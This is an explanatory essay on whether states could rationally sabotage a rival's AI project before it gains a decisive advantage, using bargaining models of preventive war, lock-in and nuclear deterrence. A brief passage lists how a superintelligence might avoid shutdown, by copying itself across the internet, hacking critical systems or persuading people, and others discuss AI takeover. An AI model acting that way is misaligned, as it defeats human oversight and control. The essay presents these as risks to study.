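# Preventive sabotage when a rival nears a decisive AI advantage

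## What are a decisive AI advantage, a sovereign AI and preventive sabotage?

Preventive sabotage means disabling a rival's AI project before it produces a system that would let the rival overpower everyone else. AI researchers have discussed it for more than a decade, and scholars of international security have recently begun to as well, mostly in relation to the United States and China.

The argument for preventive sabotage assumes that a rival is about to build an AI that nobody could later overrule. Before the AI runs, other governments can protest, bargain, copy the work or sabotage it. Once it runs, they no longer have the power to act on their objections. So anyone who expects to strongly oppose the result has a reason to act beforehand. A sceptic can challenge nearly every step, starting with whether such an AI is possible.

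A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for its holder to secure its preferred outcomes against all rivals and to keep that position indefinitely. The United States had an enormous advantage as the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it was not decisive in this sense because it lasted only four years. The *leader* is the state or developer that appears closest to gaining a decisive strategic advantage, and a *challenger* is a rival that is behind and is considering whether to act against the leader's project.

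In the usual account, an AI project could do better than that through *intelligence recursion*, fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lays out the steps. One group automates its research, its small lead grows quickly, and it uses the lead to interfere with its adversaries' AI work while it builds an economic, industrial and eventually military advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), in *The Free World Must Prevail*, thought that a head start of a few months might be enough, since those months could separate roughly human-level systems from much better ones. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that, past a certain point, the leader can hold or widen the gap permanently.

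People might then be in charge, with the AI as their instrument, or the AI itself might be. A *sovereign AI* acts on its own values across the world at large, without waiting for instructions. (Governments also use "AI sovereignty" to mean control of their own AI industry, which is a different subject.) *Value loading* means giving an AI the values it will act on. If the AI is powerful enough, the result may be *lock-in*, in which people who object to some values or institutions can no longer change them. A constitution that is very hard to amend comes close to lock-in, and it would be locked in if an AI guarded it and never permitted an amendment.

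*Sabotage* is any deliberate act that disables or degrades a rival's AI project, from an intrusion into its computers to a missile aimed at its data centre. It is *preventive* if the attacker acts now because it expects the balance of power to worsen later, and *preemptive* if the attacker believes that the other side's attack is imminent. Knocking a knife out of a raised hand is preemptive, while breaking a neighbour's wrist because they have signed up for boxing lessons is preventive and harder to defend in court. An attack on an unfinished AI is nearly always preventive, though many writers call it preemptive.

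### Three different fears

A challenger could fear conquest, permanent rule by an AI with somebody else's values, or an AI that nobody controls. Writers on the subject often conflate these fears, but they shouldn't, because reassurance about one does nothing to calm another.

In the familiar case, conquest, a state uses AI as a tool, gets far ahead of its rivals and uses its lead against them. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call the extreme version "trampling": the United States (their example) would use its advantage to undermine another country's survival. Humans stay in charge throughout, though not the ones the challenger would want.

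An AI that carries the leader's values could come to rule permanently without anyone wanting conquest. A leader might sincerely believe that its values are good for everybody, load them into a sovereign AI, and leave the AI to govern by them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that a state with a decisive advantage could move international relations from anarchy, where no authority stands above states, to hierarchy. If a sovereign AI were at the top, its subjects could not count on outliving their ruler, as subjects of a human emperor can.

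An AI that nobody controls, including the leader, could be dangerous without malice. Rendall and colleagues explain that it could do harm as a by-product, for instance by consuming resources that people need. They cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. According to IAPS, a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) that escaped American control could disempower both countries, so for China it is no better than an American decisive advantage. The leader should fear this outcome too, so a challenger worried about it might achieve more by warning the leader than by attacking. However, a leader's promise not to abuse its advantage offers no protection against an AI it cannot control.

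### Who the actors are

In these scenarios, the United States is usually the leader and China the challenger. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, which leaves open how it would react if someone else did.

Russia has a weak AI programme, so it cannot plausibly answer an American lead with one of its own, but its large nuclear arsenal still gives it leverage. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said the American economy is something like 15 times the size of Russia's. Even so, he said, Washington's leverage over Moscow has real limits, because Moscow can raise the risk of nuclear escalation on any issue it cares about enough.

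Private companies do most of the AI development in the United States, but foreign governments may not distinguish between those companies and the state. Patell and Guest note that in 2025 the US military made awards, with a ceiling of $200 million, to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They also cite research on Chinese military analysts' reactions to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The analysts treated DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. DeepMind was then based in London and owned by Google's parent company.

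### Where the idea came from

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, discussed most of these ideas in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He asked whether the first project to reach superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Rendall and colleagues also cite him as observing that states have resorted to preventive war when they feared that a rival could gain a decisive lead in power. Citing him again, they add that a state would be especially likely to risk nuclear war over AI if it could plainly see the other side's systems improving themselves at an explosive rate.

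Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI since the early 2000s, introduced general readers to the idea of using force against AI projects in *TIME* in March 2023. He called for a worldwide halt to large training runs and wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He feared an AI that nobody controls, and the strike would enforce a ban that applied to every country, including his own. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, makes a related distinction in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays published with RAND. He argues that a threat made to enforce agreed safety standards is tied to a definite violation, whereas the scenario of a first strike on a rival's AI arises partly because no such standards exist.

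By 2024 much of the discussion in Washington was about winning the AI race. Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang considered the race from the position of a state that is behind. They reasoned that if a bid for dominance gives rivals a reason to sabotage it, states could deter such bids by threatening sabotage. They named this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

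The subject is topical in 2026 because AI systems now do part of the work of building AI systems. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues wrote that the early stages of a self-reinforcing cycle are arguably visible already, because AI coding agents have become crucial to AI engineering. They cite PostTrainBench, a March 2026 test of whether AI agents can automate post-training, one of the later stages in making a language model. This falls short of intelligence recursion, in which the research needs no people. A foreign government might find it hard to tell how big the remaining gap is, and it would also have heard Donald Trump declare "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026.

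### Could anyone get a decisive advantage?

Nobody knows whether AI could give a decisive advantage over a nuclear power, and the people who doubt it have a strong case, which begins with nuclear weapons. To dominate a nuclear power, the leader in AI would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept. Patell and Guest state the condition in roughly those terms, and Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, likewise hold that AI would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation credibly. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who gave the 80,000 Hours interview with Winter-Levy, lists three ways to do this. The leader could destroy the whole enemy arsenal in one "splendid first strike", disable the networks through which the enemy's leaders order a launch, or build missile defences good enough to make the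 threat of retaliation empty.

An attacker planning a first strike has to find every enemy submarine in tens of millions of square miles of water that radar barely penetrates. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI might help by combining faint readings from thousands of sensors, but the other side can jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Missing even one submarine would defeat the purpose of the strike, because it may carry as many as 200 warheads. Winter-Levy concedes that submarines are sometimes vulnerable. For parts of the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was rather good at tracking Soviet submarines, which had to pass through narrow straits to reach the open ocean, but that still left the rest of the Soviet arsenal.

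James Fearon, a political scientist whose chapter in the Perry World House volume is the fullest statement of the sceptical view, adds that nobody could rehearse such an attack. It would chain together thousands of uncertain steps, and he cannot see how even a superintelligent planner could reliably estimate its chance of success. He also doubts the alternatives. A state can isolate its launch systems from outside networks far more strictly than it does now, and an attacker who disabled them anyway would only gain time, and would still have to attack physically or overthrow the government. Perfect missile defence would push rivals towards delivering bombs by other means. Russia's worries about American defences already seem to have helped produce Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. Fearon also reports a colleague's suggestion that, if missile submarines could no longer hide in the oceans,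 the great powers could put them in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

He argues more broadly that nuclear weapons changed how contests between great powers are decided. Before them, the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the outcome. Now the outcome depends on how much nuclear risk each side will accept, and an AI that doubled or tripled the leading country's output would not change this. Nobody invades nuclear-armed North Korea, for example, though it has 2 percent of China's population and a minuscule economy.

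The remaining doubts are about time. Fearon stresses the lag between an idea and its use, because even a brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories, training and many small decisions by people who disagree. Katzke and Futerman note that if AI spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading country would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage. Spies could shorten the lead further, an objection that Rendall and colleagues credit to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, among others. Coates, in a manuscript that Patell and Guest cite as forthcoming, concludes more generally that sole possession of powerful AI would be unlikely to yield a decisive strategic advantage, because too many demanding technical conditions would have to hold.

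*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026), however, argues that a large AI lead could make it feasible to cripple an enemy's nuclear forces with a strike, an option military planners have long considered. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, think AI-based intelligence work might make warheads and submarines much easier to locate, which would make a first strike much less risky. The disagreement is mostly about how fast AI will advance. Decoys, new torpedoes and stricter isolation of launch systems all take years, and the sceptics assume the challenger will have that time. Lalwani herself says that a very fast takeoff "could really change the calculus".

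The other disagreement is over how much power to assume AI could have. Fearon objects that if we may assume any power that physics allows, the only rational policy is to destroy all work on AI everywhere, by force if necessary, and he takes this as a reason to reject the premise. Yudkowsky more or less accepts the premise and has reached something close to that conclusion. Rendall and colleagues disagree with Fearon on this point, arguing that a threat that is hard to conceive of, as viruses were before modern medicine, is not necessarily improbable.

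The evidence so far favours the sceptics on conquest, at least if progress is slow enough for rivals to respond. They have much less to say about an AI that nobody controls. Fearon says he has no considered view on artificial agents that themselves threaten security, and a submarine fleet would do little to deter an AI that has no cities to lose. Even if the sceptics are right about conquest, a rival may not believe them. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who writes in the same Perry World House volume, argues that deterrence depends more on what decision-makers expect of AGI than on what AGI will really do, so a government convinced that it is about to lose everything could strike a project that was never going to deliver a decisive advantage.

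## When does a rival's rise make an early strike rational?

A government that expects to lose everything to a rival could still make a deal instead of attacking. War destroys some of what the two sides want, so they should be able to divide it in a way that leaves both better off than fighting would. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states sometimes fail to reach such a deal.

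He illustrates the puzzle with two people dividing $100. Either can refuse to bargain and start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50 percent chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20), and both should prefer any split that gives each more than $30. Such splits exist because fighting costs money, however much the two people dislike each other. So a government's expectation that it would gain more than it lost doesn't explain why it went to war. An explanation has to show why both governments passed over all the deals that both would have preferred to war.

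Fearon considers three answers: private information, indivisible stakes and commitment problems.

Private information means that each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and has a reason to hide them or bluff about them. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russians by revealing how it planned to win, because that would have spoiled the plan. The same problem can arise with AI because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead. One might enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its systems.

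Stakes are indivisible if the two sides cannot split them, as with the question of which prince gets the Spanish throne. Fearon found this answer the least convincing, since states can usually add money or concessions on some other issue. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, went further and argued that it is not a separate answer at all. If a war would give one prince the throne with a probability of 60 percent, the two sides could draw lots at the same odds and skip the war. What stops them is that the loser of the draw can go to war anyway. (A ruling set of values looks about as hard to split as a throne, so the point matters for AI too.)

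That leaves the *commitment problem*, in which a deal would benefit both sides but fails because one side will later be able to gain by breaking it.

### Why the leader's promise fails

A leader about to gain a decisive advantage wants to avoid an attack before then, so it has a strong incentive to promise the challenger a generous share of the gains. The challenger would accept if it could rely on the promise, but nobody can force the leader to keep it once the leader has its advantage.

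According to Fearon, the weakening side in this situation fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't fear an attack. It can have this fear without thinking the rival wicked or misunderstanding its intentions, because even a fairly decent government tends to use leverage when it has some. Fearon suggests that Russia's leaders in 1914 might have liked to promise Austria and Germany that they would not push too hard in the Balkans, but the promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that making it was pointless.

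The challenger also has a commitment problem. It cannot credibly promise to fight later rather than accept worse terms. If it could, the leader would have to keep offering good terms, and the challenger would have no need to strike now. Nuclear weapons partly solve this problem for the states that have them. A government that will still be able to destroy the leader's cities in five years, and might really do it, can let the leader's AI improve without striking. The case for waiting therefore depends heavily on whether AI could find the challenger's nuclear-armed submarines.

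### A two-step illustration

A small model, adapted from Fearon's, illustrates when the commitment problem is bad enough to justify a strike. Its numbers are invented.

The leader and the challenger divide a prize worth 1 in every period. If the challenger goes to war now, it wins with probability p, and the winner keeps the whole prize in every period from then on. If it waits until the next period, its chance of winning falls to p−Δ and stays there. War costs the challenger c. Both sides care less about the future than the present, by a factor δ per period: if δ is 0.9, a prize in the next period is worth 90 percent of the same prize today. The challenger strikes if

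p/(1−δ) − c > 1 + δ·max(0, (p−Δ)/(1−δ) − c)

The left side is the value of striking now. Receiving 1 in every period forever is worth 1/(1−δ) today, so the challenger multiplies that by its chance of winning and subtracts the cost of the war.

The right side is the most the challenger can get by waiting. The 1 is the whole of today's prize, which the leader gives up to avoid an attack. The leader cannot credibly promise tomorrow's prize as well, because by then it will be strong enough to break the promise. From tomorrow on, the leader offers only what the challenger could get by fighting at its new, worse odds, which is the expression in the brackets. If fighting at those odds would be worth less than nothing, the challenger gives in and gets zero.

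Let p be 0.5, δ be 0.9 and c be 1. The prize is then worth 10 in total, and striking now is worth 5 − 1 = 4. If the challenger expects its chance of winning to fall by only 5 percentage points, waiting is worth 1 today plus 0.9 × 3.5 later, or 4.15, so it waits. If it expects its chance to fall to zero, as it would if the leader gained a decisive advantage, waiting is worth only 1, so it strikes. In that case it would strike at any cost below 4, which is 40 percent of the prize's total value.

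A more patient challenger would accept a higher cost to strike, because it puts more value on the future periods it stands to lose. If δ is 0.99, the whole prize is worth 100 and an even chance of winning it is worth 50. The leader can still offer only one period's prize, worth 1, so a challenger facing a total shift would strike at any cost below 49, or 49 percent of the whole prize.

However, the limit never rises above the challenger's chance of winning. At even odds, no amount of patience justifies a war whose harm exceeds half the value of the prize. The harm from a nuclear war could exceed the prize's full value, because the prize is only what the two states are contesting, and people would usually rather lose a political contest than die.

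The cost of a strike also affects how long the leader's dominance would have to last for the strike to be rational. Suppose the leader would dominate completely for a while before the old balance returned. With δ at 0.9 and a war cost of 1, the challenger would strike if the domination were going to last at least two periods. With a war cost of 3.5, it would strike only if the domination were going to last at least ten. Permanence therefore matters most when the cost is high, and a challenger that could stop the project at low cost might do so even if it expected the lead to be temporary.

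### Speed matters as much as size

In the illustration, with δ at 0.9 and a war that costs 1, the challenger strikes if it expects to lose more than about 7 percentage points in one period. The threshold is this low because the leader drives the hardest possible bargain after the shift. Powell finds that even the friendliest credible bargain fails, and war follows, if the shift in one period is larger than the surplus from peace, which is the amount by which the whole prize exceeds what the two sides could secure between them by fighting. If war would cost the leader 1 as well, that happens in the illustration at about 27 points.

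Between 7 and 27 points, then, war depends on how hard the leader bargains. Beyond 27 points, the leader cannot prevent war even if it wants to, because it cannot credibly promise the challenger enough. It can credibly promise to leave the challenger only as much as the leader itself would lose by fighting to take it, and a leader with a decisive advantage would lose almost nothing.

A slow decline is much less dangerous. Suppose that the challenger's chance of winning falls from 50 percent to zero in ten steps of 5 points rather than all at once. It loses just as much in the end, but it never does better by striking. The leader can prevent a strike by giving it 85 percent of the prize in the first period and reducing that share by 5 points in each of the next seven, after which it no longer has to offer anything. It is hard to imagine Washington making such concessions to Beijing. Still,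 the leader could make a large enough offer at every step, whereas no offer it could make would be enough if the shift were sudden and total.

Powell describes a similar result, from Fearon's later work, for states that bargain over sources of power such as territory. These states never fight if each concession changes the military odds only slightly, but they fight when a single concession changes the odds abruptly, as the loss of a mountain pass might. In AI, chips and data centres seem more like ordinary territory, since a few more of them make a country a little stronger. Intelligence recursion would change the odds abruptly. People who expect AI to improve gradually therefore have a reason to expect bargaining to work that doesn't depend on their doubts about whether AI could defeat a nuclear power.

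These thresholds depend on how one models the losses from war. If war causes a fixed, one-time loss, extremely patient states give it almost no weight against an endless stream of benefits, so a tiny shift is enough to start a war. Powell thinks it more natural to assume that war permanently destroys a share of the prize. In his version, where the weakening state makes the offers and both states are very patient, a war that would destroy a fifth of the prize is rational only if the shift is larger than 25 points. If war would destroy half, no shift is large enough. So the more destructive a war is likely to be, the more a challenger should tolerate, even from a fast-rising rival.

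The challenger's present strength also matters. In *Unfair Fights*, a poster from Harvard's government department, Schub finds that the larger the initial imbalance of power, the smaller the shift needed to make bargaining fail. The same is true in the illustration, where a challenger with an 80 percent chance of winning now will strike to avoid losing just over 3 points. A stronger challenger has more to protect, and the leader's one period of concessions covers less of what it has to protect.

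### When the challenger cannot tell what is coming

So far the challenger has known exactly when its position would collapse. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) consider a challenger that doesn't know this. They argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from decisions to invest in arms. Economic growth rarely produces such shifts, as Monteiro notes in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, a summary of the article.

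A state can decide whether to invest in a programme large enough to overturn the balance of power. If its adversaries can see what it is doing, it knows that such a programme would provoke an attack, so it does not start one, and peace holds. If it can hide the programme, it may be tempted to reveal the weapon only once it is finished. Its adversaries know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence that a programme exists.

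The illustration shows how little evidence they might need. With the original numbers (even odds, a war that costs 1, δ at 0.9), suppose the challenger expects either a total shift in the next period or no change at all. It strikes if it thinks the probability of the shift is above one in six, even if the leader offers it all of today's prize. If the war would cost 3, that threshold rises to about 44 percent. If the war would cost 1 but the challenger were 90 percent likely to win, a 3 percent probability of the shift would be enough.

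Shifts in power are dangerous when they are large, fast and preventable at little loss to the challenger. The leader cannot offer the challenger enough to accept a shift that large and fast. If an effective strike would also do the challenger little harm, it can act on a suspicion, even a mistaken one.

AI fits only part of this account. In their appendix, Debs and Monteiro assume that a state arms itself only if the discounted gain from doing so exceeds the cost of the investment. An AI company, though, can expect to sell its product whether or not it upsets the military balance. A threat of attack would have to outweigh those profits as well as the strategic gain, so it is less likely to stop the investment. The commercial motive also makes the purpose of the investment harder to judge. An enormous data centre has more ordinary business uses, such as customer service, than a uranium enrichment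 plant does, so a foreign intelligence service would have to work out whether a company had also built it for something else.

A challenger, however, has to believe several uncertain things before it expects a total shift. Patell and Guest list three things it may doubt: that a decisive advantage is technically possible, that the United States is on course to get one, and that the United States would use it to destroy the challenger. A government that gave each of these an even chance, and treated them as independent, would put the probability of all three at one in eight, below the one in six at which it would strike. The numbers are invented, but they show why a leading state might be able to prevent an attack without removing every doubt about its intentions.

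Meeting the conditions would not make war certain either. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. The thresholds mark the point where a careful government could no longer find a better option than attacking, but they don't predict that it will attack.

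### Does sabotage of an AI project fit the model?

The model assumes that each state acts as a single decision-maker, that the challenger knows about the shift, that a victorious strike removes the threat, and that one war settles the contest forever. The last two assumptions are the weakest when the strike is sabotage. The assumption that the challenger knows about the shift is not much stronger, for the reasons just given.

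States are not single decision-makers, and their internal politics could make an early strike more or less likely. Powell describes a ruling faction that chooses war because victory would improve its chances of staying in power, although the country as a whole would do better with a deal. Rulers who expected to be blamed for a failed attack would instead have a reason to avoid one. In the leading state, private companies build the AI, so a government that promised a rival to slow down would have to make several competing firms obey. This gives the rival another reason to doubt the promise.

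The model also leaves out the fear of an AI that nobody controls. The leader shares that danger, so it would not gain by breaking a promise to hold back. The two sides would mostly disagree about how likely they were to lose control of the AI, and evidence might settle that question, though it could never settle who should have the decisive advantage.

Sabotage differs from a war in the usual models because it doesn't end the rivalry. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, raise a similar objection to the standard theory of preventive war, which explains why a weakening state attacks but not how the fighting solves the commitment problem. They model war as a series of battles with opportunities to settle along the way. If both sides survive, the stronger one may start rising again. A country that has lost a data centre still has its engineers and probably copies of its software,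 and it now has a grievance.

Sabotage therefore gains the challenger time, which is worth less than victory. Suppose that the challenger currently gets half of the prize in each period and expects to get nothing from the next period on, and that sabotage has an even chance of postponing that loss by three periods. With δ at 0.9, three half-shares are worth about 1.2 today, and an even chance of them is worth about 0.6. The challenger gains if sabotage costs it less than 0.6, including the cost of any retaliation by the leader. If the leader offered it all of today's prize to leave the project alone, the challenger would do better with sabotage only if sabotage cost about 0.1 or less, whereas the limit for all-out war was 4.

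A challenger should thus be willing to risk much less for sabotage than for a war it expected to win outright, and a leader should find it easier to dissuade the challenger with concessions. Sabotage is attractive because it might take very few resources. But it also risks escalation, and even a small risk is enough to outweigh the benefit. A 7 percent chance of a war whose damage equalled the prize's whole value of 10 would mean an expected loss of 0.7, more than the delay is worth.

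The challenger could try to repeat the sabotage whenever the project recovered. If that worked indefinitely, it would achieve the same result as winning a war, without the fighting. *Hedging for Better Bets* gives some theoretical support for stopping short of war. It finds that limited containment can make a rising state's cooperative behaviour more believable, and so make preventive war unnecessary even when a large shift in power is coming. But sabotage is a rough form of containment, and the leader would learn from each successful attack what to guard.

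A long sabotage campaign could also become a reason for the larger war it was meant to prevent. Powell points out that a state may attack a rival it could deter, because deterring the rival forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat once. He quotes Dwight Eisenhower, who worried in 1953 that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship. A challenger that had to disable a new project every year or two, each better defended than the last, and expected to miss one eventually, could also come to prefer a single attack to an endless campaign.

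## Does the case for striking grow if the rival's AI would fix its values for good?

In the bargaining model, the loser ends up with nothing regardless of the winner's values, but a real challenger would care what those values were. If the winner built a sovereign AI, nobody could correct the AI's values later, so a challenger that disliked them would seem to have an extra reason to strike.

Spelled out, the argument runs:

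1. The rival's project will produce an AI that gains control of the world.
2. After that, nobody will be able to change the AI's values.
3. By the challenger's lights, those values are much worse than what would happen otherwise.
4. Sabotage can prevent this outcome.
5. Preventing it is worth the risk of a catastrophic war.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the best-known case for deterrence by sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy*, and they base it on survival and power. They argue that a state with superintelligence might gain a "strategic monopoly" that put its rivals at its mercy, and that if the state lost control of the AI, everyone's survival would be in danger. Patell and Guest likewise write about threats to a country's sovereignty and survival. Neither case depends on which values anyone loads into an AI. Linking value loading to sabotage is an inference that combines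 the deterrence literature with separate work on lock-in. But the worry dates back to at least 2004, when Yudkowsky wanted a way of choosing an AI's initial values that would give people no motive to fight over them.

### Would the AI end up in charge?

Intelligence recursion is the best reason to think so. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a developer running 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, the developer would get through a decade of AI research in a year. People might then find it very hard to take back control. As Rendall and colleagues explain, a superintelligence acting to avoid shutdown could copy itself across the internet, break into critical systems to gain leverage, or persuade people not to switch it off.

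However, this is only a reason to expect that an AI would take control, not that it would then govern by the leader's values. For that, the leader would have to load its values into the AI successfully and let it rule. It is hard to see why a government would agree to let an AI rule. Rendall and colleagues expect leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests, and a president who had just acquired the power to run the world might not want to hand it over. If he kept it, the challenger would face ordinary conquest, with people in charge.

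The handover could also happen without anyone deciding on it, even under a government that would never choose to put an AI in charge. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how firms that let AI make their decisions would outcompete firms that didn't. Competition would push armies to do the same, until switching the AI off would ruin the economy and leave the country defenceless. But a gradual handover would give the challenger no obvious moment to strike, and the challenger's own firms and army would probably be handing decisions to AI too.

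A challenger could therefore be nearly certain that its rival will build very powerful AI and still think it unlikely that the result will be a sovereign AI faithful to the rival's values.

### Could its values last for ever?

*AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the fullest case that AI could fix an institution's values for good. Human values change over the centuries partly because each generation passes them on imperfectly. An AI's values would be digital information, which a machine can copy exactly, store in many places and check for errors. The AIs that enforced the values would not age, and if one began to drift, the others could restore it from a backup. If an institution worked like this and had overwhelming economic and military power, no human enemy could overthrow it. *AGI and Lock-In* concludes that such an institution could pursue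 the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. It claims that this would be technically feasible and does not predict that anyone will do it.

Human rulers have never managed anything like it. They die, and their successors have other ideas. Stalin died in 1953, and within three years Khrushchev was denouncing him to a Communist Party congress. Rulers also change their minds while they are alive, and they depend on soldiers and officials who can refuse to obey, so their subjects and their enemies usually have something to bargain with. (Change can also be for the worse. Patell and Guest point out that officials come and go and that power may alter the ones who stay, so a benign government can turn into an aggressive one. A sovereign AI with fixed and decent values would spare people that, which is why fixed values might sometimes reassure a rival.)

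An AI might also bargain with people even if it had no goodwill and shared none of their values. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) presents a simple model in which a greedy AI chooses between trading with people and stealing from them. It trades if people can credibly punish theft. Bargaining therefore requires leverage, which people would lose once the AI had a decisive advantage.

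People would also lose their leverage over a human ruler with a decisive advantage, so the contrast between human rulers and a sovereign AI is smaller than it first looks. A dictator whose army and civil service consisted of obedient AIs would no longer depend on anybody's cooperation. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI-driven surveillance might produce an "unshakable totalitarian regime" under human rulers. People could still hope that the dictator would change his mind or die, but a dictator who owned a superintelligence would presumably use it to try to extend his life.

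Even some supporters of the idea of lock-in have had doubts about it. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his argument that this may be the most important century in history. He called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that it rested on some informal notes by Riedel, a physicist, rather than an in-depth technical report. *AGI and Lock-In*, which Riedel later co-wrote, supplies much of the missing analysis.

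*AGI and Lock-In* assumes an institution that already has overwhelming power and AIs that reliably pursue its goals, but a rival might never reach that position. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI that starts out with its designers' aims may not keep them, particularly if it must compete with powerful AIs that have other aims. The leader might also choose not to fix its values, for instance by building an AI that defers to later generations. Patell and Guest note that adversaries may expect an American advantage to be temporary, because they think they will catch up or find another source of strength. Permanent lock-in seems possible, but a challenger would have to be unusually confident to treat it as the default outcome.

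### How bad would the rival's values be?

Some people expect the rival's permanent values to be terrible. One of Aschenbrenner's reasons for wanting the United States to win the race was that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule last, and Rendall and colleagues, who disagree with him about racing, call this fear reasonable. The challenger could also fear its rival's values without thinking the rival wicked. An official in Beijing could regard a liberal order permanently enforced by an American AI as the end of a political tradition he values, and an official in Washington could feel the same about an AI that enforced the doctrines of the Chinese Communist Party. Permanence would make either outcome harder to accept, because people put up with a lot of bad government in the expectation that it will end.

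But even governments that detest each other agree about a great deal. Both would want people to be alive, healthy and well fed, and a superintelligence might make that cheap. Rendall and colleagues mention that scarcity might largely disappear as a source of conflict. A world under the rival's values could then be much better than the present, even if it fell short of the challenger's ideal, and preventing it would be a poor reason to risk nuclear war.

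A government would be rash to stake its future on the more optimistic theory that any sufficiently intelligent AI would arrive at the values people would hold if they were impartial and ideally rational. If the theory were true, it would hardly matter who built the AI. But philosophers dispute it, and Rendall and colleagues point out that an AI could work out what was right and still not do it.

Often the challenger would not know what values the rival's AI would have, because the leader might not have decided or might decide in secret. The leader's public commitments might not hold, since a monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator take over the leading country from within. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to regulate AI without first settling what values it should have. They propose duties borrowed from law: an AI should take reasonable care not to harm the public,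 should not lie, and should be loyal to the person or organisation it works for. They have in mind AI assistants rather than an AI that rules. A challenger that learned its rival's AI followed these rules might be reassured by the duty of care but worried by the duty of loyalty, since the AI would be loyal to the rival.

### Would sabotage prevent the outcome or postpone it?

Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotaging an AI project would be relatively easy. They say nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, and that building one underground could take three to five times as long. If they are right, a challenger could very likely disable a particular facility.

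Sabotage would not be enough to stop a rival's AI from fixing its values for good. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that deterrence by sabotage might hold back the most advanced systems for a while, but they find it implausible that it would halt progress permanently. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would leave a saboteur with far too many targets.

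Permanence makes this objection stronger. If a rival's dominance would last only ten years, a three-year delay might use up much of that period. If its AI would rule forever, a three-year delay followed by the same AI would only postpone that rule. So a challenger that fears lock-in should count sabotage as a success only if it changes the final outcome, for instance by giving the challenger time to catch up or the two sides time to reach an agreement. A challenger with an 80 percent chance of disabling the project, and then a one-in-four chance of making good use of the delay, has only a 20 percent chance of preventing lock-in.

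### How much risk would a challenger accept?

An illustration with invented numbers can show how the premises combine. Let the challenger rate every outcome on a scale where its own victory is worth 1 and a catastrophe, such as an all-out nuclear war, is worth 0. Then let

- L be the chance that the rival's project succeeds if the challenger leaves it alone,
- s be the chance that sabotage stops a project that would have succeeded,
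- q be the chance that a strike ends in catastrophe,
- w be the value of an open contest, in which nobody has won,
- v be the value to the challenger of a world under the rival's values.

If the challenger does nothing, it can expect W = Lv + (1−L)w. It should strike if

(1−q)·s·L·(w−v) > q·W

The left side is the benefit of striking. The challenger benefits only if the strike avoids catastrophe (1−q) and stops a project that would otherwise have succeeded (s times L). It then gets an open contest instead of the rival's world, a gain of w−v. The right side is the chance of catastrophe multiplied by everything the challenger would lose if it happened.

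Let s be 0.4 and w be 0.8. The highest risk of catastrophe that the challenger should tolerate is then:

| Value of the rival's world (v) | Project has a 50% chance of success | Project has a 10% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (mildly worse than an open contest) | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 0.2 (very bad) | 19% | 3.1% |
| 0 (as bad as catastrophe) | 29% | 4.3% |

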